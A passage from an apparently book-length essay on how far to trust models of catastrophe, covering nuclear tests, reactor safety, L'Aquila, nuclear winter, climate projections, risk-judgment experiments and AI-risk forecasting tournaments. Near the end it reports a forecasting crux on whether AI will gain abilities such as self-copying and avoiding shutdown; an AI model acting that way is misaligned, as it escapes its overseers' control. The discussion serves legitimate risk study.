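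Later experiments supported the calculations that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the air. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that it happens less often than the 1946 report had assumed. Bombs also heat the air only to a few million degrees, too cool for much nitrogen to fuse. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first nuclear bomb, and the air did not ignite. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated in 1979 that igniting even the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

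The accelerator measurements are better evidence for the model than the explosions are. People would have survived an accelerator result showing that nitrogen fuses easily, so Tegmark and Bostrom's warning about survival applies only to the bombs. The deliberate exaggeration also helped, because the estimated fusion rate could be very wrong without changing the conclusion. Exaggeration would not have helped if the calculation had left out a dangerous reaction altogether. It did leave out one reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, but that reaction doesn't spread.

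### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a much worse prediction in 1954, when the United States tested the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, while *66 years ago*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The usual explanation is that the designers counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and ignored the lithium-7, which made up most of it. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, Wellerstein (2013) doubts that they simply ignored it. He says they had already planned to test lithium-7 on its own but did not expect good results.

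The model of the fallout mattered more to the people downwind. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) explain in *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test, that the planners expected the top of the cloud to enter the stratosphere, where fine radioactive dust would stay until it was no longer dangerous. The planners based this on Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which searchers could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. They supposed that the rest was in the stratosphere. But as Wellerstein points out, people seem to have monitored only the islands, and so missed the fallout that had blown out over the open sea.

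Forecasters added safety margins to their fallout predictions for the Bravo nuclear test. They assumed that fallout would continue for 12 hours instead of 6, that smaller particles would come down, and that the plume would widen more than usual. Their forecast still showed the inhabited islands as safe, but the fallout arrived within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders. The margins helped little because they applied only to dust from below the stratosphere, and dangerous dust also fell from the stratosphere.

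Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and a Defense Department agency, argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud nearly as large. They also report that before the test, Los Alamos had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists, had kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. To protect the islanders, he would have needed a different fallout model as well as a higher yield estimate.

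### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In the early 1970s, American regulators wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was, but there had been too few accidents to base an estimate on. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, proposed calculating it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, was persuaded by the idea but wondered whether they dared attempt it.

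Rasmussen used fault trees, which start with an accident, such as the loss of cooling water, and work back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if a single mistake, such as a badly written maintenance instruction, also disables both pumps one time in a thousand, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. An analyst who misses the shared cause will underestimate the risk, even with accurate data on each pump.

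The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed the study in 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the NRC's summary, they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the study had greatly understated the margins of error. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, agreed in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right although nobody could measure whether they were.

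This was an undercutting reason, and the NRC treated it as one. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, it said that it no longer considered the overall figure reliable, but it did not offer a higher or lower one. Industry consultants tried to go further. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also agreed with Lewis that the error bars were too small, and put the shortfall at a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view, that the study did not necessarily understate its uncertainty "greatly".

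On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. By then, American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years. The chance of a core melting in that time was about 2 percent if the study's figure of one in 20,000 was right, and about 18 percent if the true figure was one in 2,000. The accident was about nine times as probable under the higher figure, so it is substantial evidence against the study's figure, but not a refutation.

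The study's list of ways an accident could happen was more useful than the probability it calculated from them. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden breaking of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. The team also expected most meltdowns to harm few people outside the plant, and at Three Mile Island the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

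### The L'Aquila earthquake

At L'Aquila, in central Italy, the problem was a public reassurance that went beyond what the scientists knew. Small tremors had shaken the town for months when a government commission on major risks met there on 31 March 2009. Its scientists thought a large earthquake unlikely in the near future but said they could not rule one out. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, had told a television reporter that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed about 300 people.

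De Bernardinis had used a very simple model, and its theory was wrong. The largest of the earlier tremors had a magnitude of about 4.1. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so matching the earthquake's energy would have taken about 2,000 such tremors. Small tremors also make a large earthquake more likely for a while. An international commission that the Italian government set up afterwards concluded that the probability can rise by orders of magnitude but usually stays below 1 percent per day. Those figures justify calling a large earthquake "unlikely", but not saying there was "no danger".

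Prosecutors charged seven officials and scientists with manslaughter. Bailin and Battersby recount in *Conductive Argumentation, Degrees of Confidence, and the Communication of Uncertainty* that the charge concerned false assurances, not a failure to predict the earthquake. Residents usually slept outside when they expected an earthquake, and the prosecution claimed that the assurances had kept people indoors and caused 30 deaths. In 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court overturned six of the convictions in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld those decisions in 2015.

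Bailin and Battersby do not judge the L'Aquila case, but they argue that anyone who gives a conclusion to others has a duty to say how uncertain it is. Doing so would have been useful there. A chance below 1 percent may be too small to justify evacuating a town, which is expensive and can itself hurt people. But a family in an old stone house might reasonably spend one cold night in the car because of it, and they needed to know about the risk to make that choice.

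### Nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil fires

Scientists worried about how bombs might affect the climate long before anyone spoke of nuclear winter. Kunkle and Ristvet describe two American military reports from 1952 on whether particles from a hydrogen bomb could block enough sunlight to cool the Earth. Neither report found an appreciable chance that they could. In 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that after a nuclear war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Their conclusion was far more alarming chiefly because they included smoke from burning cities.

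Their model represented a large area by a single, average column of air. It showed how soot high in the atmosphere would absorb sunlight and leave the ground cold, but it had no winds to bring warmer air from the oceans. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and oceans. It predicted much milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn", although a summer drop of about ten degrees could still destroy harvests. The theory that soot blocks sunlight had held up, but the first model had exaggerated the effect.

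An apparent test came in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan and Turco had warned that the smoke might rise into the upper atmosphere and damage farming across South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground around the Persian Gulf, but it did not damage harvests in Asia. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who studied the smoke from aircraft, reported that the fires produced less of it than expected and that it was less black, stayed low and did not last long. Sagan later included the forecast in a published list of his mistakes.

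The failure counts against Sagan's judgement about oil fires more than against nuclear winter. Oil wells scattered across a desert burn differently from a city, so their smoke could have stayed low even if smoke from a burning city would rise. In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres and rose to 23 kilometres within two months, because sunlight warmed the soot. Nuclear winter models rely on the same process, but with much more smoke.

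Later climate models made the problem look worse again. Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that a war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet by an average of 7 or 8°C, with effects lasting more than a decade. Their model extended higher into the atmosphere than older ones, so the smoke could rise further and stay there longer. The result still depends on the assumed amount of smoke. When Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a smaller war in 2018, they found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the simulation had included too little fuel. The disagreement is now about the fires rather than the climate, and it can't be tested against a real nuclear war.

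### How past climate projections did

Climate projections are easier to check because the world has continued to warm since scientists published them. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues collected 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They compared each projection only with temperatures recorded after its publication, so no modeller could have adjusted a model to fit those records. Ten of the 17 agreed with the observations within the margins of error.

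A projection can miss because the modeller is wrong about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or wrong about how much gas people will emit. Suppose a modeller expects greenhouse gases to add 1.5 watts of heating per square metre, and calculates a warming of 0.9°C. If the heating turns out to be only 1 watt and the warming 0.6°C, the projection was 50 percent too high. But the warming was 0.6°C per watt in both cases, so the model was right about how strongly the climate responds to heating. When Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of heating, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

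In the best-known miss, James Hansen and colleagues published a middle scenario in 1988 with roughly 50 percent more warming than later occurred. They had expected people to emit more methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, than they did. Emissions were lower partly because governments had agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs. Hansen's model gave about the right warming for the heating that actually took place.

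The result gives good reason to trust such models' projections of global average temperature over a few decades. It gives much less reason to trust their projections of local rainfall, the collapse of an ice sheet, or a world four degrees warmer, where processes that hardly matter today could become important. The 17 projections also cover many of the same years and rely on much of the same physics, so their success is weaker evidence than 17 independent successes would be.

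### From model output to belief in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales to tell governments how far to believe projections for 2100. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Likelihood gives a probability: "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. Bailin and Battersby quote a passage that uses both scales. The IPCC was virtually certain that the lower atmosphere had warmed since the middle of the twentieth century, but it had low confidence in the rate of warming outside the northern middle and high latitudes.

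For the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report of 2013, research centres ran dozens of climate models with the same assumptions about emissions. In the scenario with the highest emissions, the middle 90 percent of the models projected 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century. The IPCC called this range "likely", which allows up to a 34 percent chance that the actual warming will fall outside it. Taking the models at face value would have made the range "very likely", which allows up to a 10 percent chance.

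The IPCC's experts reached "likely" by judgement, but the formula for overall probability shows how much doubt about the models is consistent with that word. Suppose the real warming would have an even chance of falling outside the range if the models were unsound for this purpose. An overall chance of 34 percent, the most that "likely" permits, would then mean a 60 percent chance that the models were unsound, since 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.34. The experts may have had much less doubt than this.

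Some doubt about the models was justified. They are not independent, because research groups share computer code and simplify the same processes in similar ways. If every model leaves out the same thing, they can all agree and all be wrong. But the word "likely" doesn't specify how the 34 percent chance of a result outside the range is split between the high and low ends, and a government worried about catastrophe needs to know how much of it lies above 4.8°C.

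In its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, the IPCC relied less on the spread of the models than it had before. Some of the newest models projected faster warming than past temperatures and other evidence supported, so the IPCC used that evidence to narrow the projections. It was then willing to call its ranges for global temperature "very likely".

### Model-land and small structural errors

In *Escape from model-land*, Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith give the Fifth Assessment's "likely" as an example of how to get from a model back to the real world. They argue that running a model ten thousand times instead of a hundred gives a more exact answer about the model, which people easily mistake for a more exact answer about the world. As with Marta's dam, they leave experts to judge how far to trust a model of something new, such as a much warmer planet. This does not quite solve the problem,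 since climate experts learned much of what they know about such a planet from the same models.

A related dispute concerns how much harm a small error in a model can do. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine someone forecasting the number of fish in a pond. Let N be the population as a fraction of the most the pond could hold. The forecaster's model gives the next population from the present one:

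next N = 4 × N × (1 − N)

The real fish follow a slightly different rule. The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. If both start from 0.2, the model gives 0.29 after three steps and the true population is 0.27. After seven steps, the model gives 0.11 and the true population is 0.37.

Forecasters handle a small error in the starting number by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each result occurs. But if the rule itself is slightly wrong, every run contains the same error, and the probabilities can be badly wrong. Frigg and his co-authors show that someone who offered bets at the model's odds could be ruined. Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth applied this argument to a 2009 British project that gave probabilities for the climate of each 25-kilometre square of the country through most of the century. The project's scientists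 had allowed for errors in their model by comparing it with others, but Frigg, Smith and Stainforth replied that this cannot reveal errors that all the models share.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin argued in 2016 that the fish model has little bearing on climate projections. The fish model fails to predict the population at a particular step, but climate scientists want averages over decades. A model could be useless for the population at step 50 and still give nearly the right average over a thousand steps. The planet's average temperature also depends on how much energy arrives and leaves, which limits how far a slightly wrong model can drift. In 2019, Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg added that no mathematical result shows that small errors usually ruin a model. Frigg and Smith replied in 2022 that they did not need such a result. Since small errors can ruin a forecast,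 they argued, people who publish exact probabilities should show that theirs are safe from such errors.

Hausfather's results favour Winsberg and Goodwin on global average temperature. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts as detailed as the hottest summer day in one English town in the 2080s, so the burden of proof seems fair for those.

### What case histories cannot show

Marta cannot learn from these cases how often models of catastrophe are wrong, because people remember the cases that make good stories. Suppose engineers had produced 10,000 reassuring safety calculations and one in a thousand was wrong. A historian who wrote a book about the ten resulting disasters would describe ten reassuring models that all failed, and would leave out the 9,990 that were right. The same selection affects warnings, since a false alarm from someone as famous as Sagan is easier to find than one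 in an engineer's files.

Calculating a failure rate would require counting all the models, including the dull ones, before knowing how they turned out. Hausfather and colleagues came close for one quantity, global temperature, by searching the literature for every early projection they could use. The Pacific bomb tests offer a rougher count. Before them, people worried that a hydrogen bomb might ignite the atmosphere, cool the Earth, start a typhoon or set off an undersea landslide and a tsunami. The Mike and Bravo tests did none of these things. Fallout did hurt islanders, although the planners had modelled that danger and thought they had it under control. Experts would seem to worry too much if someone studied only the warnings, or too little if someone studied only the injuries.

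Commander Elbert Pate, the weather officer for the tests, was wrong about both typhoons and fallout. In 1953 he warned that a large bomb might start a typhoon. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, he was also among the strongest advocates of the theory that the fallout would stay in the stratosphere, and he wanted less attention paid to wind direction. Anyone who judged him only by his typhoon warning would have called him an alarmist, even though he underestimated the danger from fallout.

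People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Three Mile Island happened sooner than Rasmussen's probability suggested, but in the way his analysis had described. Bravo's yield was more than twice the best estimate, but within a limit that Los Alamos had calculated before the test. A historian who sorts such cases into successes and failures has to decide, already knowing the outcome, which claim each model was supposed to support.

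Warnings that people heed are especially hard to score. Hansen's projection for 1988 onwards looks too high partly because governments limited CFCs, but scientists could measure the gases and check what his model implied for the real amounts. Most warnings can't be checked so easily. If the people of L'Aquila had slept outside that spring and no earthquake had come, many would have called the advice a false alarm, even though, at a risk of less than 1 percent, more than 99 in 100 such warnings should be followed by no earthquake.

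## Experiments on how people judge scenarios and models

Psychologists can study why people trust some warnings and ignore others by describing the same event to similar groups in different ways and comparing their answers. Historical cases seldom reveal the reason because they differ in so many ways. In some experiments people trust a model or a story too much, and in others too little.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

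In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

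Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, a tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. Derek Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), also found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true, but explained this differently. Koehler argued that people temporarily assume the possibility is true to see how well it fits the evidence. They then look for evidence and interpret it on that assumption, and neglect the alternatives. Marta has been doing something similar for weeks, because to check her program she has to suppose that the dam is failing and see whether the water behaves as it should.

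Later research has mostly supported the general finding. Tešić and Hahn write that giving people an explanation of an event consistently raises their confidence in it. But trying to imagine an event can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Students who tried to picture themselves catching a disease with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who only read about it. People may therefore underestimate the likelihood of catastrophes that, unlike a burst dam, are hard to picture.

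Vividness can also lead people away from the alarming conclusion. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about murder cases in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. They took the chance of a coincidental match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

### Detailed stories

Each detail Marta adds to her scenario of the warm week in March, the muddy water and the breach makes it less probable, because all of the details have to be true together. But each detail may also make the scenario more convincing. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the conjunction fallacy as judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

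In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it. Of other students asked which statement they would bet on, 56 percent still chose the second. Expertise in the subject did not help much. Doctors made the same mistake 91 percent of the time when they ranked how likely a patient was to have various symptoms.

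Two of their other experiments are closer to forecasts of catastrophe. In April 1982, they asked some of a group of 245 students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and others to estimate the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 percent for any such flood and 3.1 percent for one caused by an earthquake. That July, they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent, while the other put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break at 0.47 percent.

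Some critics think that people misunderstand the Linda problem, for instance by taking "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that such a misreading can't explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one of the two statements. A more charitable explanation is that the question may have reminded the second group of a way relations could break down. If so, the first group overlooked Poland, and its estimate was too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment does not show which one to change.

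The wording of a question can also prevent most of the errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. Many gave a higher figure for the second group, although it is part of the first.

| How the question was put | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
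| In percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that the errors disappear when the question is about numbers of people. Hertwig and Kahneman published joint experiments in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The errors shrank in some versions but persisted in others. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the high error rates do not show how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

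### Lists of causes

A list of causes can have a similar effect to a story. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of a claim H against an alternative K depends on the support for each, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind:

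judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(K))

Suppose the town councillor hears that the dam might fail, and her support is 2 for failure and 8 for the dam holding, so she judges failure 20 percent likely. If Marta then says that the dam might fail through seepage, overflow or a jammed gate, the councillor thinks of more reasons it might fail, and her support for failure rises to 3. Her estimate becomes 3/11, or 27 percent, although she has learned nothing new about the dam. Tom could bring it back to 20 percent by listing ways the dam might hold, if that raised her support for the dam holding from 8 to 12.

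This tendency, called unpacking, can also make people more accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 percent. When other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73 percent, which was closer to the true figure of about 92 percent. A higher total may therefore mean that people have remembered possibilities they should have counted from the start, rather than that fear has made them exaggerate.

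Some lists lower people's estimates instead. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming typical examples of a category made little difference, while naming unusual ones lowered the estimate for the whole category. Giving a probability for each item on a list can also lower the estimate. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people recruited online that the chance of catching an infection from fleas was 58 percent. One group read about one kind of flea, a second about seven kinds, and a third about the same seven kinds with the chance of infection from each, such as 8 percent, adding up to 58 percent. Everyone then marked how likely infection seemed on a line from "Not likely at all" to "Extremely likely", scored from 0 to 100.

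The average was 56 for one kind of flea, 61 for seven kinds, and 48 for seven kinds when each kind's chance was given. In another of their experiments, 308 people read about a medicine that caused headaches in 70 percent of patients by affecting one protein. Some also read that it caused headaches in a further 0.001 percent by affecting another protein. This group thought headaches less likely than the others did, although the chance described to them was slightly higher.

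The line had no numbers, so these scores may reflect how likely the outcome felt more than the percentage people would have given if asked. But engineers often write safety reports as lists of accidents, each with a small probability. Such a report could make readers feel safer than the total probability warrants, while the same list without the numbers could make them feel more threatened.

### Causes missing from the list

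Readers can also misjudge a list because of what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starter, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch, and gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems".

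Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starter, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given these three a total of 39 percent, so the second group should have given about 47 percent to "all other problems". They gave it 14 percent, and assigned most of the missing failures to the battery and the fuel system. Fischhoff and colleagues found that professional mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake, giving "all other problems" about 22 percent when it should have had about 44.

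*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People might be unable to think of the missing causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (some might count a faulty ignition as a battery problem), or they might trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The experiment supported the first two explanations but not the third. People who distrust a diagram's author may therefore still fail to notice what is missing from it.

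This leads people who rely on reassuring models to underestimate the risk. Suppose an engineer lists every way she can think of for a dam to fail and calculates their combined chance as 1 in 10,000 per year. If she thinks her list covers 86 percent of all failures, she will put the total at about 1.2 in 10,000. But if it covers only 53 percent, as the shortened car diagram did by the first group's estimates, the total is about 1.9 in 10,000. Her list might leave out landslides, for example, without her or her readers noticing.

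The same mistake makes alarming models look too certain. Suppose Marta lists every way she can think of for the dam to survive a full reservoir, and gives them a 10 percent chance in total. If she thinks her list covers 86 percent of the possibilities for survival, she will put the chance of failure at about 88 percent, but if it actually covers only 53 percent, she should put it at about 81 percent. Similarly, someone who argues that humanity cannot survive some new technology because each of five proposed safeguards will fail may be overlooking safeguards that nobody has proposed yet.

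In both examples, the small probability should be about 1.6 times the estimate. But the car study can't show that real lists of disasters omit this much, because the researchers chose which branches to remove.

### Abandoning a model after it errs

People can also be too quick to give up a good model. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reported five experiments with more than 2,000 participants. In the first, about 360 people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done on their course. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants chose whether to rely on the model's forecasts or their own, and could earn money for accuracy.

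Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts and how each one turned out. They were less likely to choose the model than participants who had not seen it perform, and this was true even of many who had seen it outperform them. The human forecasts were worse in all five experiments. Their errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in predicting students' success, and nearly twice as large in ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes.

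Later studies found limits to this aversion. In 2018 the same three researchers found that about 70 percent of people chose to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly, compared with about half of those who had to accept the forecasts unchanged. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's. When about 200 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, they moved further towards a suggested answer if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier findings.

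The aversion is a mistake only if whatever people use instead is worse. Dietvorst and his colleagues could show that it was, because they had many results to count. If Marta's prediction of next month's water seepage is wrong by 20 percent, the company might reasonably trust her model less. But it would be odd to replace the model with a manager's untested hunch. His hunch might have been wrong by 60 percent, and nobody would know unless he had written it down.

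### Correcting for a vivid model

These experiments give Marta an undercutting reason to doubt her model. After weeks of imagining the dam's failure, she would probably feel confident in the model even if it were unsound, so her confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiments also suggest that she should usually lower her estimate if she has spent far more time thinking about how the dam might fail than about how it might hold. They fit Cowen's suspicion that people who talk about AI destroying the world frighten themselves, although people who often imagine a prosperous future with AI could have the same bias.

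The size of the correction is mostly guesswork. Marta's program would output 90 percent whether or not she found floods easy to picture, so any bias must come from her own judgements, chiefly her 80 percent chance that the model is sound. Suppose her weeks of work multiplied her odds that the model is sound by 3.4, the ratio between the two estimates in Istanbul. Without the bias, she would put the chance that it is sound at about 54 percent. With a fallback probability of 2 percent, her overall probability of failure would then drop from 72 percent to about 50 percent. With a ratio of 1.4, as in the flood experiment, it would drop only to 67 percent, and either figure would justify lowering the reservoir.

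She also has to avoid making the same correction twice. If she has already lowered her confidence because she passed 10 bad calculations out of 30, those 10 include any she missed because she was too absorbed in a model. Lowering it further for vividness would count some of those mistakes again.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to an engineer modeling a dam. Most of the participants were students or people recruited online, who spent a few minutes on questions about cars, elections or fleas and had little or nothing to lose. Even the forecasters in Istanbul answered a quick question, unlike those who later spent months debating human extinction in a forecasting tournament. An engineer who works on one dam for weeks has more time to notice her mistakes, but also to grow attached to her model.

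She can use some of the methods that reduced the errors. She could write an equally detailed account of how the dam gets through the spring, since explaining a plausible alternative usually weakens the effect of explaining the first outcome. She could ask how many of 100 similar dams would fail, and how many would fail in the way she describes. She could also ask an engineer who has not seen her list of causes to write one, then look for causes that appear on only one list.

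## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys on AI catastrophe

Marta could ask fifty other engineers how likely the dam is to fail and compare their median answer with her own. Researchers have done something similar for catastrophes caused by AI, surveying thousands of people who work on the technology and paying smaller groups to argue about the risk for months. The results are good evidence of what informed people believe, but they are evidence about the danger only if those people know something that bears on it, and it is hard to tell which of them do.

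### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Over four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. They were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

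The organisers could score a forecast for 2024 after two years, but not a forecast of extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback is slow and short-term signs of long-term outcomes are hard to find. For long-term questions, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone tries hard to find the right answer, that answer should be the best guide to what the others will say. In a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method worked as well as ordinary scoring. But if nobody can find the right answer, it rewards people for knowing each other's opinions.

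The forecasters gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Half of each group gave a figure between the lower and upper quartiles.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median probability was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Each group had a reason to think itself more reliable, since the experts knew more about AI and the superforecasters had better forecasting records. Conciliatory views of disagreement therefore may not require them to have moved further than they did.

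How a question is asked can change the answer far more than the discussion did. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, cites a test in which the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median 2 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

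titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a guess stays close to a number that the person already has in mind. The lightning example may have pulled the answers down, but percentages may also have pulled them up, since people seldom use percentages below 1. Wherever the truth lies, at least one of the two medians is wrong by a factor of more than 700. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and might have been more consistent.

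### The concerned and the sceptics

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. It found the concerned participants, who were experts, through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

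The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that concerned and sceptical participants made little progress in narrowing their disagreement. The median concerned participant began by giving a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20 percent. The median sceptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

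The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their estimates) that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between their estimates.

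Part of the reason is that, under Carlsmith's rule, sceptics must consider any discovery that would greatly raise their credence unlikely. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 percent and says that a discovery would raise it to 12 percent must think the discovery no more than 1 percent likely.

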